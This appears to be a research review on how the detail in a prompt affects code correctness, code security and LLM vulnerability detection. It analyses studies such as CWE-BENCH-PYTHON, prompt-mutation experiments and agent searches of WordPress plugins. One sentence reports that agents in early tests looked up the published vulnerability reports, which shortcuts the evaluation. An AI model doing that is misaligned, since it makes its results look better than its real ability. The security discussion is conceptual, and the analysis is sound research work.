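Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) wrote the prompts for *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* by hand to study how the quality of a request affects the security of the resulting code. For their dataset, CWE-BENCH-PYTHON, they chose eight of the broadest categories in the CWE catalogue, known as pillars, and 33 more specific weaknesses within them. Security experts designed five tasks for each weakness, each solvable with a single Python function. The tasks involve situations in which programmers often introduce the weakness, but the prompts do not ask for insecure code.

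Each of the 165 tasks has four prompts, which makes 660 primary prompts. The levels imitate people with different amounts of experience:

| Level | Imagined writer | Content of the request |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Expert engineer | Precise and complete |
| L1 | Intermediate developer | Clear aims and main steps, with some edge cases only sketched |
| L2 | Junior programmer | The aim and a rough structure, without data types, input checks or error handling |
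| L3 | Novice | Only a general business need, sometimes with contradictions |

For the web shop, an L0 prompt could specify the search function's inputs, the table to search and what to return when no customer matches. An L3 prompt might mention only that staff need to look people up. L0 is the most detailed level here, whereas many other sets give the highest number to the most detailed prompt.

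Wang and colleagues base the levels on clear goals, complete information and logical consistency. All three decline from L0 to L3, so a difference in results between levels does not show which of them mattered. Contradictions also differ from missing details, because a model can fill a gap with a sensible choice but cannot satisfy two conflicting requirements.

Three experts wrote the prompts, and two computer science professors reviewed them. Each prompt has two variants with the same meaning. One uses different words and sentence structures, and the other lists the requirements in a different order. A language model helped write the variants, and experts checked them. The variants bring the dataset to 1,980 prompts and let researchers measure sensitivity to wording at every level of detail.

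### Damaging a finished prompt

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, introduced one kind of defect at a time into existing prompts. They used HumanEval, whose problem descriptions average 231 characters, and 1,055 programming competition problems from LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench problems usually have a long description, a list of constraints, rules for input and output, and several examples.

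The table shows the three types of change, or mutation, applied to a HumanEval problem where the task is to insert a number between every two neighbouring items in a list.

| Mutation | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical vagueness | Broader words and less informative names | The function `intersperse` becomes `place_between`, and "number" becomes "value". |
| Under-specification | One requirement removed | The number goes "into" the list, with no mention of where. |
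| Syntax and formatting | Typing and layout errors | A parameter name loses a letter, and a colon disappears. |

Adding typing and layout errors to a prompt mainly tests sensitivity to wording, while removing a requirement reduces the information in the prompt. Lexical vagueness changes the wording and also removes some information. For example, the vaguer HumanEval prompt uses different words and omits the data types in the function's signature.

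GPT-5-mini made the mutations according to written rules, which the researchers refined until the results were good enough. A mutation was skipped if the prompt had no removable requirement or too little text for it. The process produced 3,651 damaged prompts. The tests stayed the same, so a program still had to meet requirements that the prompt no longer stated.

A second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, judged whether each damaged prompt had the intended change and no other (compliance) and whether a real developer might plausibly have written it (naturalness). For vagueness and formatting errors, at least 99% of prompts passed on compliance and at least 96% on naturalness. When requirements were removed, compliance was only 89% on HumanEval and 85% on LiveCodeBench, where naturalness fell to 61%. The judge therefore found that about one in seven of these LiveCodeBench prompts had the wrong amount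 removed or some other change.

Three researchers then checked a sample of 100 mutations and settled disagreements by majority vote. They agreed with the judge on 97% of the compliance ratings and 86% of the naturalness ratings. However, the judge approved about 95% of mutations on average across the types and benchmarks, so someone who always answered "yes" would have matched its compliance ratings almost as often in a sample divided evenly among them. The check therefore gives good evidence that most mutations were sound, but little evidence that the judge could recognise the bad ones.

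The published examples also show how difficult it is to remove exactly one piece of information. A LiveCodeBench problem originally asked for an array of "distinct positive" integers, and its mutation removed both words, which are arguably two requirements. In the HumanEval example, the mutation removed the statement of where the number should go but left an example in which inserting 4 into the list 1, 2, 3 should give 1, 4, 2, 4, 3, so a careful reader can still recover the requirement.

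For *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025), Larbi, Akli and colleagues had earlier made incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reuses published variants of three benchmarks and counts contradictory descriptions as under-specified, so a score on "under-specified prompts" may reflect both missing and conflicting requirements.

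### Measuring how much detail a prompt contains

When prompts are built from fields, listing the fields in each prompt is enough to describe its detail, without a number. PartialOrderEval measures detail by the amount of text, which is easy to count but includes repetition. To see what the longer summaries added, Zi and colleagues also had a language model label their contents with 20 kinds of information, such as the input format, the treatment of edge cases and the steps of the method. The labels identify which information is present, but they depend on the model's judgement, and the researchers checked only a sample of its labels.

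Kim (2025), in *DETAIL Matters*, used perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. If a text has *N* tokens, its perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where *P* is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the earlier ones. For a text of two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Unexpected text has a higher perplexity.

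Kim's dataset has 30 reasoning tasks, six of which are about understanding code. GPT-4 wrote a detailed version of each task and then rewrote it twice, each time following an instruction to keep the core question but remove guidance and constraints. The average perplexity was 45.7 for the detailed prompts, 30.3 for the middle level and 18.9 for the vague ones. Kim took this steady fall as evidence that the rewriting had worked.

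Perplexity is weak evidence here because it measures how surprising the words are, not how much they help with the task. Typos make a prompt less predictable without adding information. "The fault is in line 6" and "the fault is in line 4" would have nearly the same perplexity, but only one is right for the Java function. Nobody checked the rewritten prompts by hand either, although removing a constraint can change which answers are correct.

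Measures based on vocabulary have a similar problem. *Prompt Engineering* (2025) rates an adjective as more specific if it has fewer meanings, and averages the ratings of individual words to score a prompt. In its example, replacing "dog" with "poodle" raises the score for nouns from 19.36 to 20.60. A bug report could contain many precise nouns and still leave out the faulty line.

*PROMPT2BOX* (2026) describes prompt length as a strong baseline for measuring specificity. It compares length with a learned measure, the volume of a box that represents each prompt in an abstract space. The learned measure did better on two collections of general instructions and conversations. For this comparison, however, *PROMPT2BOX* assumes that models get lower scores as prompts become more specific, whereas Zi and colleagues ask whether scores rise or stay level.

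More detail in a prompt can make a task harder or easier. In an open conversation, a more specific request usually sets more conditions for the answer, so there are more ways to fail. But in a coding benchmark, the hidden tests stay the same, and a fuller prompt reveals more of what they require. A measure that predicts difficulty in conversations may therefore be a poor measure of how much useful information a coding prompt contains.

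### Keeping other differences out

The sets also differ in how they handle length and in what their makers checked.

| Prompt set | Length | Checks and restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Camporese and Massacci | Grows slightly with the marker and more with the description | The marked function still compiles |
| Zi and colleagues | Grows with detail | No complete solution word for word; 0.8 threshold with one model |
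| Wang and colleagues | Similar at all levels | No security advice or implementation instructions; expert review |
| Akli and colleagues | Slightly shorter when a requirement is removed | Model as judge; 100 mutations checked by people |
| Kim | Falls from 124 to 57 tokens on average | Perplexity only |

A model may respond differently to a longer prompt regardless of its content. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping all four levels at a similar length, but a vague prompt then needs filler, which could distract the model or contain hints. In the sets by Kim and by Zi and colleagues, length and detail increase together, so it is impossible to separate their effects using the scores alone.

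PartialOrderEval's rule against complete solutions still allows a lot of oracle information. The full description of the Fourier problem gives every step in order and names the C++ library function that reverses the signs.

The 0.8 threshold makes the top of the scale depend on one model. The researchers edited or regenerated 25 of the 120 ParEval descriptions because Qwen2.5-Coder-14B fell short of the threshold with them. They later evaluated the same model, so its high scores on these prompts are partly a result of the selection. They did not adjust any descriptions to suit the other models. The summaries, selections and masked versions all come from these descriptions and may carry over some of this advantage.

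The threshold also seems to apply to averages, although Zi and colleagues write that the prompts reached it "for all problems". Qwen2.5-Coder-14B later scored 0.86 on the full HumanEval descriptions with one program per problem, so it failed 23 of the 164 problems. A failure with the fullest prompt could therefore still be due to a faulty description.

For security tasks, the main risk is that a detailed prompt also contains security advice. Wang and colleagues prohibited such advice at every level of detail, along with instructions that could lead to insecure code. For example, a prompt may ask for bold text but may not require a particular HTML tag, because inserting a user's text between tags can create a vulnerability.

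The rule is hard to apply when security is part of what the function has to do. The L2 prompts leave out input checks and error handling, which implies that fuller prompts can include them. One of the eight pillars, CWE-703, is the failure to check for or handle exceptional conditions. For CWE-703 tasks, a complete functional description may state the requirement that is checked in the security review, even if it never mentions security.

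## How a fuller task description changes code correctness

Zi and colleagues tested the PartialOrderEval prompts on eight open models, four each from the Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3 families. All date from 2024, and only one has more than 14 billion parameters. Each model wrote one program per prompt with greedy decoding. Scores generally rose as the prompts became more detailed, but some problems needed far more detail than others.

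### From no description to a full one

The table shows pass@1 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on HumanEval and on ParEval-OpenMP, the 60 ParEval problems that require code using several processor threads. OpenMP is a programming interface for such code.

| Prompt | HumanEval | ParEval-OpenMP |
|---|---:|---:|
| No description | 0.280 | 0.483 |
| 200-word summary | 0.921 | 0.800 |
| Full description | 0.860 | 0.967 |
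| Benchmark's original prompt | 0.866 | 0.667 |

On HumanEval, most of the gain came from the first few dozen words. The score was 0.799 with a 50-word summary, 0.860 with 100 words and 0.921 with 200. With the full description, the model solved a net ten fewer problems than with the 200-word summary. Zi and colleagues suggest that a very long prompt may overload or confuse the model. The drop could also have other causes, because a different model wrote the summaries and each score is based on one program per problem.

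On ParEval, scores rose more slowly but kept rising as the description got longer. On the 60 single-threaded problems, the model scored 0.800 with the original prompts, 0.867 with 75 words of description, 0.900 with 150 words and 0.983 with the full description. It solved 40 of the OpenMP problems with the original prompts and 58 with the full descriptions.

Even without a description, the model solved 46 HumanEval problems and 29 OpenMP problems. These prompts still contain the function's signature, and a name such as `prefixSum` reveals much about the task. The model may also have seen some HumanEval solutions in training. Akli and colleagues cite estimates that 8% to 18% of the benchmark overlaps with training datasets.

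The length of a description predicts the score poorly. When Zi and colleagues kept a random 80% of the paragraphs in the full HumanEval descriptions, the model scored 0.747, lower than with the 50-word summaries. A short summary covers the whole task, whereas a random selection can omit an essential step or disrupt the order. The model also did better with the original HumanEval descriptions than with the 50-word summaries, although the two are about the same length. In the published version of the study, Zi and colleagues therefore conclude that their results depend on the quality of the details and the difficulty of the task as well as on length.

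### Which details came with higher scores

Zi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label the kinds of information in each summary. Nearly all the summaries stated the goal, whatever their length. Five other kinds became much more common as the summaries grew:

- the main behaviour of the function
- the format of the input
- the format of the output
- the treatment of edge cases, such as an empty list
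- an ordered breakdown of the steps

Recommendations of a particular algorithm or data structure increased less, perhaps because a list of steps already implies them.

Zi and colleagues suggest that the five kinds of detail above explain much of the improvement. Their evidence is indirect, because it shows only that these details and the scores increased together. A 100-word summary may add both the edge cases and the steps, so a higher score can't show which helped. Finding out would require removing one kind of detail at a time, which Zi and colleagues leave to future work.

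### Did the models lack only information?

The prompts give reason to doubt that the model could already write parallel code and lacked only details of the tasks, although the rise from 0.667 to 0.967 on the OpenMP problems could mean this.

One problem asks for the prefix sum, or running total, of a list. The original prompt includes an example in which 1, 7, 4, 6, 6, 2 becomes 1, 8, 12, 18, 24, 26, so there is little doubt about what the function should return. The hard part is dividing the work, because each total depends on all the earlier numbers.

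The 25-word summary gives the method. The program splits the list into chunks, finds the running totals within each chunk, and then adjusts them. With two threads, the chunks [1, 7, 4] and [6, 6, 2] have running totals of [1, 8, 12] and [6, 12, 14]. Adding 12, the last total in the first chunk, to each total in the second gives the required [18, 24, 26].

The summary therefore gives the model a design taken from the reference solution, whereas the original prompt left that work to the model. If a model succeeds with such a prompt, we know it can turn a sound design into working code, but we don't know whether it could have found the design from a clearer statement of the task.

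Reworking 19 of the 60 OpenMP descriptions to suit this model also contributed to the gain, but is unlikely to explain all of it, because the Llama models showed a similar rise.

A fairer test of missing information would add only what the hidden tests require and the model can't work out. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) attempts this with tasks from several benchmarks, including *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), in which an agent has to change a real codebase. An agent is a model that can take a series of actions, such as opening files and running programs. If a hidden test calls a new function by a name the agent can't know, even a correct solution will fail. Giving the agent the name fixes this, but a hint taken from the solution can also reveal how to do part of the task.

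In one task, the agent must add a function that detects a computer's language settings. The shorter hint gives the function's name, inputs and file. The fuller hint is 13 times as long and includes the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* found that names, locations and inputs improved scores without disclosing the solution. Descriptions of behaviour improved scores further but, according to a language model acting as judge, disclosed parts of the solution.

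Revealing more names made little difference. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 91 of 131 SWE-Bench Pro tasks when the hints covered only the names shared by the solution and its tests, an average of 1.2 per task. With broader selections of up to 17.2 names per task, it solved 92 to 95. Each result comes from one run, so the difference could easily be run-to-run variation.

### Removing requirements from finished prompts

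Akli and colleagues took the opposite approach and damaged complete prompts. They tested eight open models with 6.7 to 34 billion parameters, and also GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the average change in pass@1, in percentage points.

| Change to the prompt | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer wording | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typing and layout errors | −1.5 | −0.4 |

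The stronger models were not immune on HumanEval. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each lost 9.7 points when a requirement was missing.

On LiveCodeBench, the average change is small, but many individual results change. Akli and colleagues counted how often a model failed with the original prompt but passed with the damaged one (a fix), and how often the reverse happened (a breakage). With vaguer wording, the ratio of fixes to breakages, averaged across models, was 0.99 on LiveCodeBench and 0.40 on HumanEval. With a requirement removed, it was 0.89 and 0.20. Akli and colleagues conclude that damaging a detailed prompt helps about as often as it hurts.

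However, the average of 0.89 depends heavily on StarCoder2-15B, which had twice as many fixes as breakages but solved only about 7% of the problems. Together, the ten models had 294 fixes and 387 breakages, a ratio of 0.76. GPT-5-mini had 65 fixes and 105 breakages, and its score fell from 52.5% to 48.5%. If fixes and breakages were equally likely, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time. Missing requirements therefore probably hurt one of the two strongest models, even on LiveCodeBench.

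The ratio also depends on how many problems the models could already solve. With the original prompts, they solved an average of 73% of HumanEval problems but only 24% of LiveCodeBench problems. GPT-5-mini failed only six HumanEval problems, so it could have at most six fixes. The next table therefore gives breakages as a share of originally correct results and fixes as a share of originally wrong ones. The counts for typing and layout errors follow from Akli and colleagues' published totals.

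| Benchmark and change | Breakages | Fixes | Fixes per breakage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HumanEval, vaguer wording | 195 (16%) | 79 (18%) | 0.41 |
| HumanEval, requirement removed | 240 (20%) | 47 (11%) | 0.20 |
| LiveCodeBench, vaguer wording | 430 (17%) | 411 (5%) | 0.96 |
| LiveCodeBench, requirement removed | 387 (15%) | 294 (4%) | 0.76 |
| LiveCodeBench, typing and layout errors | 338 (13%) | 296 (4%) | 0.88 |

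Vaguer wording broke almost the same share of correct results on both benchmarks. It was less likely to fix a wrong result on LiveCodeBench than on HumanEval, but LiveCodeBench had far more wrong results to fix. The difference between 0.99 and 0.40 therefore comes largely from the difficulty of the problems, and is weak evidence that richer prompts protect models from vague wording.

### The road-network example

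In one LiveCodeBench problem, roads of different lengths connect cities, and the program has to find the shortest journey that visits them all. The network has no loops, so there is only one route between any two cities.

The published example has roads with a total length of 9, of which the longest is 4. These figures fit a network with a central city and three roads, of lengths 2, 3 and 4, each leading to another city. Travelling along every road and back would cover a distance of 18. But the traveller doesn't have to return to the start, and so saves the distance between the first and last cities. The saving is greatest when these are as far apart as possible. Here the longest route between two cities is 3 + 4 = 7, and the answer is

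$$2 \times 9 - 7 = 11.$$

With the original prompt, the model subtracted the length of the longest single road instead of the longest route, and got 18 − 4 = 14. Akli and colleagues then deleted the line that limited each road's length to between 1 and 1,000,000,000, and the model wrote a correct program. It finds the city farthest from an arbitrary starting point, then the city farthest from that one, and uses the distance between those two cities as the length of the longest route.

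Akli and colleagues think the deleted limit misled the model. They suggest that the limit and the prompt's warning about overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the computer to store, drew attention to the largest road length. The mistaken formula fails on the star-shaped network above, in which every road meets at the centre, because the longest route uses two roads. This contradicts their claim that the formula is correct for star-shaped networks.

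The example shows that a shorter prompt can be followed by a better program. It doesn't establish why, because the overflow warning stayed in the prompt and each version was tried only once. A stronger test would sample many programs from both versions and also try deleting a different line of about the same length. A correct program didn't need the deleted limit, because Python's integers don't overflow.

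### Redundancy in the prompt

Akli and colleagues offer two explanations for their results, one of which is that LiveCodeBench prompts repeat much of their information. For example, if the description no longer states that a list is sorted, the sample inputs may still show it. HumanEval prompts have fewer places where a model could find a lost requirement, although the problem about inserting a number between items still had an example that revealed it.

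The best evidence that a fuller task description improves code correctness comes from comparing missing requirements with typing and layout errors. On LiveCodeBench, removing a requirement made 15% of correct results incorrect, only slightly more than the 13% for typing and layout errors. On HumanEval, removing a requirement lowered the average score by 11.8 points, while typing and layout errors lowered it by only 1.5.

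Akli and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives to different parts of its input as it generates text. On HumanEval, 60% to 86% of the attention went to the description. On LiveCodeBench, 30% to 50% went to the input and output formats and the samples. This fits the explanation, but attention to a passage doesn't show that the model used it to replace the missing information.

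Alternatively, the requirements deleted from LiveCodeBench may have mattered less than those deleted from HumanEval. Removing "between every two consecutive elements" from a HumanEval prompt changes the task, whereas removing the limit on road lengths from a LiveCodeBench prompt does not. Deleting the same requirement from prompts with and without the samples that repeat it would test for redundancy directly, but Akli and colleagues did not do this.

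### Misleading cues

The other explanation is that a familiar word, name or number can lead a model to reproduce a solution it has memorised for a different problem. In one example, a program can exchange each country's currency for the next country's, and must end up with as much of the last currency as possible. The model's program worked backwards from the last country, so money gained in an early exchange was never carried into later ones. When the prompt referred to "resources" instead of currencies, the model wrote a program that worked forwards and got the right answer.

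Akli and colleagues examined by hand 54 of these fixes that Claude Sonnet 4 made after a requirement was removed. They concluded that the removed constraint had led the model to read the input in the wrong format in 21 cases and had suggested the wrong algorithm in 19. They also examined 52 fixes that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B made after the wording was made vaguer, and attributed 14 to new variable names and 14 to more general terms.

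The researchers came up with these explanations after seeing which prompts worked, and one can often find a plausible reason for a difference between two programs. They did not analyse the breakages in the same way, which could have shown whether similar changes were just as likely to do harm. With vaguer wording, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also had the highest ratio of fixes to breakages of any model, so it may not be typical.

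Typing errors in the prompt produced 296 fixes on LiveCodeBench, almost exactly as many as removing a requirement did. Most of the fixes that followed removing a requirement may therefore have little to do with which requirement was missing. Any change to the prompt can lead a model to write a different program, and some of those programs will happen to be correct.

Akli and colleagues looked for problems that a changed prompt fixed in at least two models, as a sign that the original prompt was at fault. They found 27 when a requirement was missing and 69 when the wording was vaguer, but about 30 and 60 would be expected if each model's fixes were spread randomly across the problems. The evidence is slightly better for problems that vaguer wording fixed in at least three models, since there were 15 and chance would produce about six. But problems at the limit of several models' abilities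 could produce the same pattern.

The fixes seem genuine, because the tests ran an average of 91% of the lines in the fixed programs. Their cause is less certain, and Akli and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses that need controlled experiments.

They ran one such comparison on HumanEval, rewording the description with and without renaming the function. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.7% with the original prompt, 96.3% with only the description reworded, and 89.0% with the function renamed as well. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B also lost more from the new name than from the reworded description, but GPT-5-mini lost more from the description. Names clearly can influence the result, but in these cases the original name helped the models, either because it described the task or because it cued a solution from their training data.

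### Reconciling the two studies

The results are compatible because the studies changed different kinds of information. Zi and colleagues' shortest HumanEval prompts lacked basic requirements, and scores rose quickly as the summaries added them. Akli and colleagues removed one requirement from a finished HumanEval prompt, and scores fell. Both results suggest that a model needs a prompt that states what the program should do.

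Once a HumanEval prompt contains the requirements, further explanation adds little. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 142 problems with the original prompts and 141 with the full descriptions. ParEval problems are harder to solve even when the task is clear, so the model benefited from a design. Akli and colleagues never added designs to LiveCodeBench prompts, so their results don't show whether models would benefit from them, though the models had plenty of room for improvement.

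Neither study supports the rule that extra detail never does harm. Zi and colleagues found that the rule generally holds for average scores, apart from the dip on HumanEval. On individual problems, exceptions are common. Both studies used greedy decoding and took only one program per prompt, so many of these exceptions could disappear or reverse with several samples per prompt.

### When developers write the specification

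In these experiments, the researchers took the missing information from an answer they already had. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, studied what happens when developers have to supply it themselves. They asked 72 developers to write a Python function with the help of ChatGPT-4o, a model from 2024. One task was to suggest meeting times within "typical working hours", which the task description did not define. The other was to check whether limited resources could satisfy a set of requests.

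A third of the developers could prompt the model as they liked. Another third had to fill in a short template before prompting, with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest had to fill in a longer template that also covered edge cases, rules for choosing between valid answers, behaviour to avoid, and invariants (conditions that must always hold).

| Group | Average failures in 33 hidden tests |
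|---|---:|
| No template | 21.54 |
| Short template | 19.67 |
| Longer template | 11.38 |

The longer template reduced failures by 47% and the short one by 9%. The raw differences between the groups were statistically significant. After adjustment for other factors, the longer template still roughly halved the expected number of failures, but this effect was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only one of the 72 programs passed every test.

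Onagh and Nayebi also examined which parts of a specification were associated with better results. Programs passed more tests when the specification included invariants and fewer when it included acceptance criteria, but the longer template asked for invariants and the short one for acceptance criteria. These comparisons therefore largely repeat the difference between the two groups and don't show that acceptance criteria are harmful.

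Developers without a template overestimated the share of hidden tests their programs would pass by about 23 percentage points, while those with the longer template underestimated it by 22 points. Writing down the requirements may have made people more aware of what could go wrong, though it did not make their estimates more accurate.

### Short requests to coding agents

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the detailed reports in coding benchmarks with requests that people had sent to coding agents. About 88% of the real requests contained a problem statement and at most some minor context, compared with only 7% of the benchmark tasks.

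They then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble real requests and tested seven models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7 Plus and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model worked as an agent and attempted every task three times. The share of tasks solved fell for all seven models, by 6.4 percentage points on average. The drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for new features.

Kim and colleagues removed fields from the bug reports one at a time to find out which information mattered. The table shows the average effect for four models.

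| Change to the bug report | Average change in tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| Same information in a casual style | 0.0 points |
| Minor context, software environment and steps to reproduce the bug removed | −1.8 points |
| Desired behaviour also removed | −8.0 points |

Removing the desired behaviour from the task description caused a statistically significant loss for all four models. For example, a report that a program crashes on empty input doesn't specify whether the program should return an empty result or display an error message. The agent can often find the crash by running the code, but running it won't show which response the user wants. This may be why the steps to reproduce a bug mattered so little.

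Kim and colleagues removed the reproduction steps while the desired behaviour was still in the prompt, which limits the comparison. The desired behaviour remained valuable in the other combinations they tested. For new features, including the reason for the request helped most, but only one of the four models performed significantly worse without it. The experiment did not include the leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

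In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in three coding agents. They kept the original requests and listed the requirements each request left unstated, an average of 4.5 per task. For example, one request is about a program that wrongly removes spaces when it imports TSV files. An unstated requirement is that imports of CSV files, a similar format, should keep working as before.

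The agents solved an average of 31.5% of the 163 tasks. The most common problem was failure to recover unstated requirements, which accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of runs, depending on the agent setup. This suggests that newer models still struggle with under-specified requests. But Zhou and colleagues reached these figures by examining failed attempts, so the figures do not show how many of the tasks the agents would have solved if the requests had included the missing requirements.

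### When the tests are too narrow

A model can score lower on an under-specified task without writing worse code. For *SWE-Bench Pro*, people added requirements and details of the expected functions to the original problem statements. Without these additions, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored much lower. *SWE-Bench Pro* attributes the drop partly to tests that accept only a narrow range of solutions, so they can reject code that does what the request asked.

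Similarly, in Akli and colleagues' experiment, when a HumanEval prompt no longer specifies where to insert a number, a program that puts it at the end of the list may be a reasonable answer to the new prompt but still fails the original tests. Onagh and Nayebi's tests also included rules that were missing from the task descriptions. In all these experiments, the drop in score reflects both the model's mistakes and reasonable choices that differ from those in the tests.

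## Naming the type of weakness when a model looks for vulnerabilities

A hint that names a type of weakness narrows a model's search for vulnerabilities in existing code. It may also make the model more likely to label any code vulnerable, so a higher detection rate alone doesn't show that the hint helped.

### Searching four WordPress plugins

Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, had six models search the complete source code of four plugins for WordPress, a system for building websites. The models worked as agents. Each plugin had one publicly known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit without logging in:

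| Plugin | Type of vulnerability | Lines of PHP code |
|---|---|---:|
| FormGent | Path traversal: access to files outside the intended folder | 330,925 |
| Popup Builder Block | SQL injection | 12,156 |
| Responsive Lightbox | Stored cross-site scripting: the site saves an attacker's script and sends it to visitors | 17,462 |
| W3 Total Cache | Remote code execution: an attacker can run commands on the server | 351,690 |

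There were five prompts. The OWASP Top 10, which two of them mention, is a widely used ranking of types of web vulnerability.

| Prompt | What to look for | How to work |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | "Find vuln." | No method |
| Simple general | Anything in the OWASP Top 10 | A role, a task and an objective |
| Simple specific | The type that the plugin really has | Same as simple general |
| Advanced general | Anything in the OWASP Top 10 | A more detailed role and a four-step analysis |
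| Advanced specific | The type that the plugin really has | Same as advanced general |

The last four prompts cover every combination of scope and complexity, so the experiment can separate the effect of naming the weakness from the effect of a longer prompt. All five prompts included an instruction not to browse the internet, because some agents had looked up the published vulnerability reports in early tests.

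Each model received every prompt three times for each plugin, which produced 360 reports with more than 1,600 findings. A report counted as a detection if one of its findings matched the public proof of concept in vulnerability type, web address and the input an attacker would use. The last column of the table shows how often a model's three runs of a prompt on a plugin all had the same result, either found or missed.

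| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | All runs | Same result each time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 70% | 65% | 63% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 50% | 45% | 48% | 95% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50% | 35% | 60% | 48% | 75% |
| Codex GPT-5.4 | 45% | 50% | 45% | 47% | 85% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 35% | 30% | 45% | 37% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 50% |

Overall, the specific prompts had higher detection rates than the general ones, while the advanced prompts did about as well as the simple ones. The simple specific prompt worked best for three of the six models. Claude did best with the two specific prompts, but MiniMax did best with the simple general prompt and worst with the advanced specific one. Qwen 3.5 did better with the advanced prompts, and Codex with the simple ones.

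The specific prompts are unlikely to have done better only because they made the models more suspicious. A detection had to identify the right place in the code, so a vague warning didn't count. Claude and the Qwen models also reported fewer findings with the specific prompts than with the low-effort and simple general ones, and one of Claude's reports from a low-effort prompt listed 48 findings.

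### How much four vulnerabilities can show

No model found the vulnerability in Responsive Lightbox in 90 attempts, 36 of them with prompts that named cross-site scripting. The plugin neutralises special characters in the input but then rearranges the text so that an attacker can insert code. Models that examined the line of code that does this concluded that the input was safe. They may also have assumed that a setting needed for the attack was off, as it is by default. Naming the type of weakness can direct a model to the right line, but doesn't help if the model then misjudges that line.

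The highest score a model could have reached in practice was therefore 75%. Claude's 38 detections in 60 attempts all came from the other three plugins, where it succeeded in 84% of its attempts. The three closed models, Claude, Codex and Gemini, found the FormGent vulnerability with every prompt, so their comparison between prompts depends mainly on two vulnerabilities.

Each combination of model and prompt had only 12 attempts, so one extra detection raised the rate by eight percentage points. MiniMax's rate rose from 35% to 60% between two runs of the same prompts. This makes it hard to say which prompt suits any one model. Even Qwen 3.5, which scored 35% in all three runs, got the same result each time for only half of its combinations of prompt and plugin.

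The advantage of naming the weakness is more credible in the pooled results of the six models, because the four main prompts differ in a controlled way. But pooling only adds more attempts on the same vulnerabilities, so four other plugins could give a different result.

### Running the prompt once per class

A user searching for unknown vulnerabilities doesn't know which type to name. Neef and colleagues consider the hint acceptable because the user could repeat the prompt with each of the most common and dangerous types. The user would then not need to know the type in advance, but this procedure differs from the one in the experiment.

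Checking a plugin for all four types would take four runs, three of which might name a weakness that the plugin doesn't have. The experiment included no such runs, so it doesn't show how many false alarms they would cause. Four short reports could also contain more findings than one long report. Neef and colleagues did not have the capacity to check the other findings, some of which may be false and some real but previously unknown.

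The general prompt should also get four runs in a fair comparison. Suppose it finds a vulnerability 40% of the time and the correct specific prompt finds it 60% of the time. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of four general runs finds it is

$$1-(1-0.4)^4\approx 0.87,$$

which is higher than the chance for the single run that names the right type. Repetition would help much less with a model like Gemini, which nearly always had the same result. For such a model, a series of specific prompts might still be the better use of four runs.

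### Why hits and false alarms can rise together

Suppose a developer has repaired the web shop's search function. It still takes a surname and queries the database, but now sends the surname separately from the SQL command, so the database can't run the surname as part of the command. The hint "check for SQL injection" seems relevant to both the old and new versions. A model that detects a surname and a query but doesn't trace how the surname reaches the query may flag both.

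Naming a type of weakness can also suggest to the model that the code is faulty. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Shahriar and colleagues added information about the author, a framing of the task, or the verdict of an earlier analysis to functions from PrimeVul. All eight models were susceptible to these cues. Shahriar and colleagues concluded that such cues mainly change how willing a model is to flag code, not how well it distinguishes faulty code from sound code. A type of weakness is more useful information than an author's name, so its effect may differ.

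Suggestion can also make a model less likely to detect vulnerabilities. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) gives the example that a note saying code comes from a long-time contributor might suppress detection, while a note saying it comes from a first-time contributor might improve it.

The next table shows two possible effects of a hint, using invented results for 100 vulnerable functions and their 100 repaired versions.

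| Prompt | Vulnerable functions flagged | Repaired functions flagged | Net score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No hint | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Hint helps the model tell them apart | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Hint only makes the model flag more | 60 | 50 | 10 |

An experiment with only the vulnerable functions would show the same gain of 20 detections in both cases, so the repaired functions are needed to tell the two cases apart. The net score, which subtracts reversed pairs from correct ones, equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, because pairs in which the model flags both versions add equally to both rates and cancel out.

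Repaired code is a hard test because it may differ from the vulnerable version by a single line. Harmless code from elsewhere is usually easier to judge safe, but it shows whether naming SQL injection causes false warnings, which a user who runs one prompt per weakness type also needs to know. The plugins that Neef and colleagues tested always contained the weakness named in the specific prompts. The plugins' developers had already released fixed versions, and running the same prompts on those would have provided a comparison.

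### The same hint on vulnerable and repaired code

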